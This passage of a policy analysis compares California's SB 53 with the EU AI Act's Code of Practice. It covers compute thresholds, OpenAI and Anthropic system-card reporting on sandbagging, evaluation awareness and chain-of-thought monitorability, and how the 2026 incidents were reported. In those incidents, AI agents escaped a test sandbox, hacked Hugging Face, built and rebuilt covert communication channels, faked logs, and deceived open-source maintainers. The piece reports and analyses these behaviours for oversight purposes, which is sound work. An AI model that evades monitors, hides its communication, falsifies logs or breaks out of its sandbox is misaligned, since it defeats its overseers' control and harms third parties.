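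There is also a less flattering reading that doesn't involve small rivals. OpenAI had already paid for these safeguards, so a law requiring competitors to pay for them too would remove a disadvantage it had just acquired. This reasoning is self-interested, but it's also a standard argument for regulation, since companies that take precautions alone can lose ground to those that don't.

The Next Web reports another suspicion, from Business Insider reporter Pranav Dixit, that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, found its claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to policymakers.

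OpenAI asked for the amendment with only days left in California's legislative session and didn't say whether it would monitor models during training if the amendment failed, so the request committed it to very little. OpenAI had still changed its position, since it was supporting a duty that would have applied to its own conduct a month earlier. AB 1, introduced in December, addresses some of the same issues.

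### The thresholds in numbers

The EU threshold is based only on training compute and is set at 10^25 operations. California's is 10^26, and most of its duties also depend on revenue. Meta reported using about 4 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. That is about four times the EU threshold and 40% of California's.

The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 is a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that is just as capable. SB 53 has no such mechanism. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust parts of the law by regulation when they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the state's Department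 of Technology must review the law each year. The department can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The revenue test uses the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, meaning companies under the same control, so modest sales of its own would not exempt SpaceXAI. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are well above the $500 million threshold. Mistral is less certain to be a large developer, and it may not have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations either. Alibaba and Baidu have enough revenue, but it is unclear whether they have trained a model above the computing threshold.

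A capable model can fall below both thresholds. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token (a piece of text) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two figures together and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Later Chinese models may well have used more. But OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, warns that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones, so the thresholds may exclude some models with dangerous abilities.

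In April 2025, the usual worry was that fixed thresholds would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. But a threshold can catch more models every year and still miss some of the most capable ones when developers find ways to get more ability from each operation.

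### Claude models below California's threshold

That seems to have happened at Anthropic. Its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Later training could bring these models back under SB 53. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to teach a model to predict text and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the Act applies, although neither stage would have been enough by itself. An update could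 also take a model over the threshold after release.

But backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure already includes this later training. Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, so they stay below the threshold even under the Act's broad way of counting. It is less clear how the Act would treat a small model trained on a larger model's outputs. The larger model's training contributed to the result, but the Act doesn't mention that kind of contribution.

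Anthropic itself is still covered if it has "trained or initiated the training" of even one model above the threshold, in the wording quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, but a reply to backslashN points out that the most powerful ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Anthropic has also published an SB 53 framework, which suggests that it considers itself covered. So it must have a framework, follow it, and protect whistleblowers.

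The duties tied to a particular model are different, because they apply only to "frontier models" as the Act defines them. For a Claude model below the threshold:

- Anthropic need not publish a transparency report when it releases the model.
- It need not send Cal OES summaries of assessments of the model's internal use.
- If the model deceives Anthropic to subvert its monitoring, this is not a critical safety incident, however dangerous the deception.

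The last point is the most serious for scheming. An efficiently trained model could be as capable of evading oversight as one trained with twice the compute, but only the second would trigger a report. Anthropic could extend its framework to its smaller models, but it is debatable whether the state could enforce promises about models outside the Act.

The gap is smaller in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25 operations instead of California's 10^26, and the Commission can also designate models that don't exceed 10^25. As a signatory, Anthropic must report on its covered models to the AI Office regardless of what California requires. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25, as AB 1 proposes, would probably close most of the gap.

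If SB 53 doesn't require a report on most Claude models, the law can't be the direct cause of what Anthropic publishes about them in its system cards. Comparing its reports on models just above and just below 10^26 might help isolate California's influence, but Anthropic would first have to disclose which models fall on each side. Other developers' totals are mostly unknown, so it's hard to tell whether Anthropic is unusual.

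Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit development partly by "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. A limit based on loss would account for efficiency gains that a computing threshold misses, but it would not cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model would learn to exploit faulty rewards. California's threshold includes the computing used in that stage.

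### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could make much of this irrelevant by pre-empting state laws (overriding them with federal law). A moratorium proposed in summer 2025 would have replaced most state laws specific to AI with "essentially nothing", as the Institute for Law & AI puts it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order in December 2025. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal pre-emption effort since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can direct the government to challenge a state law in court but can't repeal it, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

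The more recent congressional proposals would replace state duties with federal ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have restricted state laws for three years and created federal duties on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

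The sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, it would require safety frameworks and independent checks, and would base coverage on spending on AI research and development. A spending test could cover a company like Anthropic however efficiently it trains each model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

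Pre-emption could still weaken protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill as introduced gives them no way to report violations. Employees are among the few people who could notice that a company had described its training falsely. If the federal law displaced SB 53's protections without replacing them, developers might publish better-audited frameworks while their staff had less protection for reporting problems that auditors missed.

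By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither proposal. Any bill still pending lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lehane expects an opening for a national law early that year and wants the law to include mandatory safety standards. According to The Next Web, Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, points out that some firms that now want regulation had tried to eliminate most state AI laws less than a year before OpenAI's August request.

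## Whether developers' reports on deception and loss of control have become alike

OpenAI and Anthropic now report on most of the same aspects of deception in their models, but their methods differ so much that readers can compare few of the results. The EU Code and SB 53 probably explain only part of this similarity. Companies were writing about many of these subjects before either applied, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both reacting to incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In late 2025, several other developers published far less about how they tested their models.

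### What companies published before the duties applied

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from July 2025, the month before the European duties began. Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched companies' public documents for passages relevant to each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. The documents included the safety frameworks and model cards of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

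Much of the draft therefore consisted of measures that several companies already claimed to take. A signatory that covers a subject in 2026 may have covered it before the Code existed, so finding that subject in a new report is weak evidence that the Code had any effect. The count is also a limited baseline because it covers the whole chapter and doesn't show how common passages on deception were. A passage could also be relevant without being detailed. Stelling and colleagues were looking for precedents and did not judge whether any company complied.

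Some developers had also addressed loss of control voluntarily. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind's commitment to assess abilities that could help a model "undermine human control", and an OpenAI system card that discussed loss of control among a model's effects on society.

Even the official definitions of loss of control differ. The Code's definition allows that people might regain control, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and may take vast resources to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A company that reports on coding agents exceeding their permissions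 is mostly describing deviations.

### Eight developers in November 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight developers' reports with the Code's appendix on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported several ways of doing this, such as giving the model tools or extra attempts. The institute's entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

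The split roughly follows who had signed the Code's safety chapter, with xAI as the exception. But the models compared for Meta, xAI and DeepSeek (Llama 4, Grok-4 and R1) all came out before the duties applied in August 2025, so the gap is poor evidence of how those companies responded to the Code. A company may also use a method without mentioning it.

Even the companies that reported their methods used different numbers of attempts. Anthropic gave results over five attempts for some virology questions, and OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests and 50 in tests of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

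The number of attempts allowed can greatly change the result. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten would succeed at least once in about 41% of trials with five attempts, 72% of trials with 12, and over 99% of trials with 50. If the companies had tested the same model on the same task, one could have reported moderate success and another near-certain success. OpenAI didn't specify which evaluations used which techniques, so readers couldn't have corrected for the difference.

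### Two system cards from the same week

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. By then SB 53 had been in force for eight months and the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers. The table compares the two cards on seven items that relate to scheming.

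| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate underperformance | Told the model to sandbag; it evaded monitors built to catch this | Looked for sandbagging in internal use and found none | No |
| Deceptive propensity | Tests of false claims in coding and search tasks; simulation of internal use | Automated audit; tests of honesty; monitoring of internal use | Partly |
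| Awareness of being tested | Mainly from written reasoning | From written reasoning about graders and from the model's internal workings | Partly |
| Readability of reasoning | Whether a monitor can infer behaviour from the reasoning; how well the model controls its reasoning | How well the model controls its reasoning; whether it can complete covert tasks undetected | Partly |
| Training pressure on the chain of thought | "Fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading | No section on this; a review of training data for reward hacking, lying and reasoning about graders | No |
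| Internal use | Describes safeguards, monitoring and a restricted first phase | Reports what monitoring caught; updates a separate risk report | Partly |
| Outside evaluators of alignment or autonomy | The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research | METR, on the model's ability to speed up AI research | No |

Both companies address six of the seven items directly, which is a good deal of overlap for documents that no regulator designed. But the table covers only two companies, so it can't show whether reports from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers have become more like theirs since 2025.

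The cards have more in common in the subjects they cover than in their use of the law's terms. Anthropic's card has no section named after loss of control and discusses the risk under "autonomy" and "alignment". OpenAI covers similar topics under "alignment" and "monitorability". If the Code had shaped the layout of these documents, its four compulsory risks would probably be more visible as headings.

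The Code's influence is easier to see in Anthropic's treatment of manipulation. Anthropic tested whether its model could run influence campaigns and compared the result with its "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". Both "tier" and "harmful manipulation" are the Code's terms. Anthropic also has a single compliance framework for SB 53 and the Code, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its main framework for catastrophic risks. The legal terms may therefore appear mostly in a document that fewer people read.

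Both cards contain unflattering results. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". These results are some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the predictions that mandates would make reports vaguer or lead companies to choose measures they score well on. These two cards are unusually long, and a company that expected to look bad could publish a shorter one.

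The cards differ most on training. OpenAI's statement about grading is useful, but the words "significant" and "direct" leave room for small or indirect pressures. Anthropic examined how its model behaved in training, which could reveal that a task rewards cheating but does not address whether a grader read the chain of thought. The general description of training also seems to change little from one card to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "no meaningful differences" between that part of Anthropic's November card and earlier versions.

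### Matching headings, different methods

Both companies write about sandbagging, but OpenAI mainly tested whether its model could hide it, while Anthropic looked for signs that sandbagging had happened. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, the model evaded even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another model review 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, according to *Section 4b*, an outsider's summary of that model's system card.

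OpenAI's result is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's, because if one strong model can sandbag without alerting a specialised monitor, a reviewer reading another model's transcripts could miss sandbagging too. The two results would be much more informative if each company had run both tests. A model that shows no sign of sandbagging might be hiding it, unless tests show that it can't.

Readability has a similar problem. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning by retraining it on paraphrased reasoning, which would have destroyed any code that depended on particular words. The model solved about 86% of mathematics problems with either the original or the paraphrased reasoning, but only 16% when the reasoning was empty. This suggests that the useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

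OpenAI instead had a second model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether it had exploited a flaw in a coding test. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. Multiplying the two shares would give 0.72 for a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90%, and zero for one that flags everything. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote less and left out evidence the monitor needed.

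A model could pass Anthropic's paraphrasing test and fail OpenAI's test, because paraphrasing exposes hidden codes but can't reveal what a model left out. OpenAI's score can also mislead. In one group of tests, monitors that saw only the models' actions caught Astra more often than they caught GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI explains that Astra scored better there because it was worse at concealing the confidential figures it had leaked.

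The companies' reports are most alike on what they call chain-of-thought controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. For instance, OpenAI asked models to reason in alternating capital and small letters, or to think about something other than the question. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its reasoning.

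The companies drew different conclusions from similar findings. Anthropic called its results on controllability and covert tasks "weak evidence" that the model might be harder to monitor. OpenAI treated controllability as an early warning and began investigating why it had risen during training, though it did not quantify its limit for further losses of monitorability.

### Why the figures for test awareness don't compare

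In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a seemingly equivalent figure of 35% for Mythos 5.1, taken from Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.2, which gives 43% for the newer model. These figures don't support the conclusion that Claude recognises tests about four times as often as Astra.

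OpenAI counted awareness that the model expressed in writing. Anthropic's investigators could also detect unwritten awareness, because they used tools that read a model's internal workings. This would tend to raise Anthropic's figure, but Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the awareness appeared to influence a specific choice, which would tend to lower it.

The test situations also differed. OpenAI replayed real tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn. Anthropic used automated audits, which put a model in invented situations. Apollo Research's tests of Astra suggest how much this matters. Apollo found written awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Astra's rate therefore ranged from about a tenth to about a half, even though the testers looked at written reasoning each time.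 Because the rate depends so much on the setting, a comparison could favor either company.

Developers could more usefully report how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of this. OpenAI partly addressed it when comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, by excluding simulated tasks on which either model had written about being tested. Astra received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on the remaining tasks, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. This is mildly reassuring, but excluding those tasks can't correct for awareness that neither model put into words.

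*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside experiment, used a more direct method. It put models in an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat, then added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and used one main environment, and peralice describes it as tentative. Still, companies could run the same comparison on the same tasks, and the size of the drop would be roughly comparable across them.

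Common measures would also have to stay the same for a while. For Astra, OpenAI tracked 11 kinds of misbehaviour in coding work, up from six. It also renamed one of its measures of whether models game their tests and warned that some values may not match those in earlier cards. These changes may all be improvements, but they make it harder to follow even one company's models over time.

### One model, two testers

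The tests of Astra's hacking behaviour show why outside evaluators matter more than shared report headings. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did.

UK AISI gave Astra simulated, difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. In some runs it invented identities and made helpful contributions to an open-source project so that the maintainers would trust it and accept malicious code. Nothing real was at risk, and Astra often suspected this, so it's unclear whether it would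 do the same outside a simulation.

OpenAI published both results and warned that its own zero didn't prove that Astra would respect boundaries elsewhere. Its own result alone would have given readers a much more favourable view of the model, yet a company could satisfy a reader looking for "tests of unauthorised behaviour" with either one.

Apollo, an outside tester, had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo thought Astra's low rates were not much evidence either way, because the testing period was short and the model showed high awareness of being tested.

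### METR's template

Templates could quickly make safety frameworks similar. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary developer, so a company can copy whole paragraphs. In November 2025, after California had passed SB 53, METR revised its August version, adding that law as a source and marking which passages came from the Code, from SB 53, or from neither. It also added a section on reporting risks from internal use.

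The template goes further on scheming than either regime. In the August version, METR included a risk tier for models that could sabotage a developer's own safety work, for instance by subverting its monitoring or making a successor model misaligned. The suggested mitigations at that tier include:

- avoiding training tasks that reward behaviour resembling sabotage
- not training the chain of thought to look aligned
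- avoiding large-scale use of designs that let a model reason in a form people can't read, or being open about the risks if competition makes such designs necessary
- monitoring the chain of thought automatically before using the model widely inside the company

If a developer adopted this text, SB 53 would require it to keep the text's commitment on training. But METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers or mitigations, and a company could copy the rest of the template without them. Two frameworks might then match closely except on the practices most relevant to scheming.

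METR writes that it doesn't believe the template is "state-of-the-art" or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it isn't what METR would recommend without regulation. If several companies copied it, their frameworks would become more alike but not necessarily safer. There is little sign that OpenAI or Anthropic needed it, since each uses a framework with its own structure and thresholds. The template is probably more useful to a company writing its first framework.

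Parts of the template also came from the companies. Its biological risk tier refers to the point at which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had decided to treat their models as potentially dangerous. A new developer that copied the tier would adopt its competitors' earlier judgments in language written to satisfy a regulator.

### The Signatory Taskforce

The other formal channel is the Signatory Taskforce. The European Commission says its purpose is "a coherent application of the Code". The Code had 29 signatories when the Taskforce began, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*.

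The Taskforce may well make reports more alike, because companies that get the same answer from a regulator have good reason to write the same thing. But discussions like those CADE describes, on forecasts and on scenarios for harmful manipulation, would affect the confidential Model Reports first. Those reports could become more alike while the public system cards remain as different as before.

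One discussion does resemble what the companies later published. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how models behave in the real world (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*). Less than two months later, the cards from OpenAI and Anthropic both drew on evidence from internal use. The discussion may have influenced the cards, but OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' coding agents before Astra, and any developer whose models can recognise tests has an obvious reason to look at real use too.

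### Other reasons for the similarity

Earlier voluntary commitments are the strongest rival explanation. METR based its template on both the Code and its own survey of the elements that companies' safety policies already shared, which it published in March 2025, before the Code was final. Together with the precedents that Stelling and colleagues found, this suggests that the Code's drafters and the companies drew partly on the same material. If so, the documents would probably have been similar even if the Code had never taken effect.

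Shared research explains much of the cards' content on deception specifically. OpenAI took its tests of controllability and monitorability from published papers. Both companies also use SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires that test or any particular measure of controllability. Companies can adopt a convincing test within months of its publication, and they may feel some pressure to do so when a competitor has reported results.

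Shared evaluators have had a smaller effect so far. UK AISI tested Astra, and the contents Mowshowitz lists for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card include a section on UK AISI's testing. An evaluator that ran the same tests on every company's models would do more for comparability than any template. But UK AISI designed its hacking test specially for Astra, in response to recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. It also used an established set of tests for whether a model sabotages safety research, and found no sabotage.

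The incidents of 2026 may also explain some of the similarity. OpenAI attributes its strict new controls on training and evaluation to the Hugging Face attack, and it designed the test with the planted target afterwards. Anthropic says it raised its risk estimate because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Both companies had learned of the same kind of failure, so they would probably have written about it in the same month whatever the law required.

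Imitation is harder to detect. In their September cards, Anthropic and OpenAI both track whether a model reasons about how it will be graded, and both look for this during training. Anthropic calls it "grader awareness" and OpenAI calls it "metagaming". The cards were published two days apart, so neither company could easily have copied this from the other's card. But OpenAI had already reported on metagaming for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic could have picked up the idea then, or both companies could have taken it from research on reward hacking.

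The law's influence is most plausible for internal use, which SB 53 specifically requires large developers to address in their frameworks. But the reason OpenAI gives is that its own Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before it can use a model like Astra internally. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow that framework, so the law may have made the requirement harder to ignore without creating it.

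Meta would be the most informative comparison, because it is outside the Code but is subject to SB 53 if it has trained a large enough model. If Meta's reports came to match its competitors' on internal use, but not on subjects that only the Code covers, that would be fairly good evidence that each regime was shaping the documents it governs. If they matched on everything, shared research and imitation would be the better explanation.

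## Whether regulators learn of loss-of-control events and can check what they are told

System cards mostly describe tests that a developer chose to run. Incident reports should cover cases when a model does something its developer didn't plan, as several models did in summer 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report it. OpenAI told the European Commission, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to.

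### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an environment with almost no outside connection. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test, although nobody had instructed them to attack a real company.

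Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, and named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

Later accounts made the attack look less sudden. According to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which draws on a 5 August conference talk by two OpenAI employees, the models had been sharing information through a channel that OpenAI never intended them to have. OpenAI found the channel and closed it, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI's monitoring had missed all this for about two months, until an unrelated outage exposed it.

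In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation they had carried out with OpenAI's permission. About 1,200 agents had found the channel and 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The investigators also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. An agency spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the incident failed to meet.

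Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that didn't occur. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining kind is deception of the developer, which KQED's description of the law omits.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare the incident with each element of that category. In July, they thought one could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs make deception much easier to establish. Snow gave his answer about two weeks before the investigation that revealed those logs.

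The state could also have reached its result by applying the exclusion for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." KQED reads the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. Their reading seems closer to the text, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a bystander. Under KQED's reading, a developer could test one dangerous ability and never have to report anything else the model did during the test.

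The most likely obstacle is the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with little financial loss and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. A reasonable counterargument is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both on a small scale. A developer that hadn't expected such behaviour should have raised its estimate of the risk, though perhaps not materially.

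Arnold and Llerena also object that SB 53 requires an incident report only once someone already has the kind of information the report is supposed to provide. To decide whether the incident qualified, an official would need to know how hard the environment was to escape and whether the agents had concealed their actions.

A compulsory report might have added little in this case. OpenAI commented publicly five days after Hugging Face's announcement, while SB 53 would have allowed 15 days from discovery and required only a brief description. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The lack of a reporting requirement matters more when a developer would prefer to stay silent. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the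 law either. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

### Whether Europe's five-day rule covered an unreleased model

The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI signed the whole Code, and breaking into another company's live systems seems to be a serious breach. But although Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market.

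Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

The case for a duty to report is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other model. OpenAI's phrase "an even more capable pre-release model" suggests that Sol was already on the market, and if so, the exemption is a poor fit for Sol's part in the attack. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI attributed the attack chiefly to an internal research model that it never released.

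The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI hadn't planned such a test, but its models acted on real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks it would need updating if the exemption is that broad.

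The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Lagodinsky replied that this is "not enough for legal certainty". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already set out several ways the Act might cover internal use. For example, it might apply to a developer that runs an internal system abroad but gives the output to staff in the EU. That argument applies better to a model that employees use for everyday work than to one confined to a test. Pistillo also takes seriously a separate exception for scientific research and development.

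act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Code's incident commitments as applying throughout a model's life, including before deployment. On that reading, OpenAI, as a signatory, had promised to report within five days whether or not the model was on the market. But the Code is voluntary, and if Article 55 doesn't apply to the model, it is doubtful that the AI Office could fine a signatory for missing the deadline.

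### How the Commission found out

On 31 July Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". One official added that the companies would provide more information (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The day before, Anthropic had announced that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

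Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, gave a different account, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The officials are the better source on this point because they were describing their own contacts with the companies. Benifei may not have known about a confidential briefing.

If the officials are right, OpenAI may have met the five-day deadline whether or not it applied. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack five days after Hugging Face did and had told the Commission by then. This conclusion depends on two uncertain assumptions: that a briefing counts as a report, and that OpenAI did not link the attack to its own models before 16 July. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed filing a formal incident report on the Hugging Face attack.

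OpenAI did file a report on a different incident. In spring 2026 its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, generating roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said a report had arrived, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. The Next Web points out that the date is very important because the rule prohibits undue delay, especially since Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew of the incident weeks before the company said anything.

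It is also unclear whether the wiki case fell under the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, its 15-day limit for serious harm, or neither, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable damage. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that in another case, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

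| Incident | How the public learned of it | What the EU received | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | A briefing before OpenAI's announcement | No, according to Cal OES |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Anthropic | A briefing before Anthropic's announcement | No, according to press reports |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Outside researchers, then OpenAI | A formal report on an undisclosed date | No, according to press reports |
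| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Press reports in September | No formal report when the press asked | Unclear |

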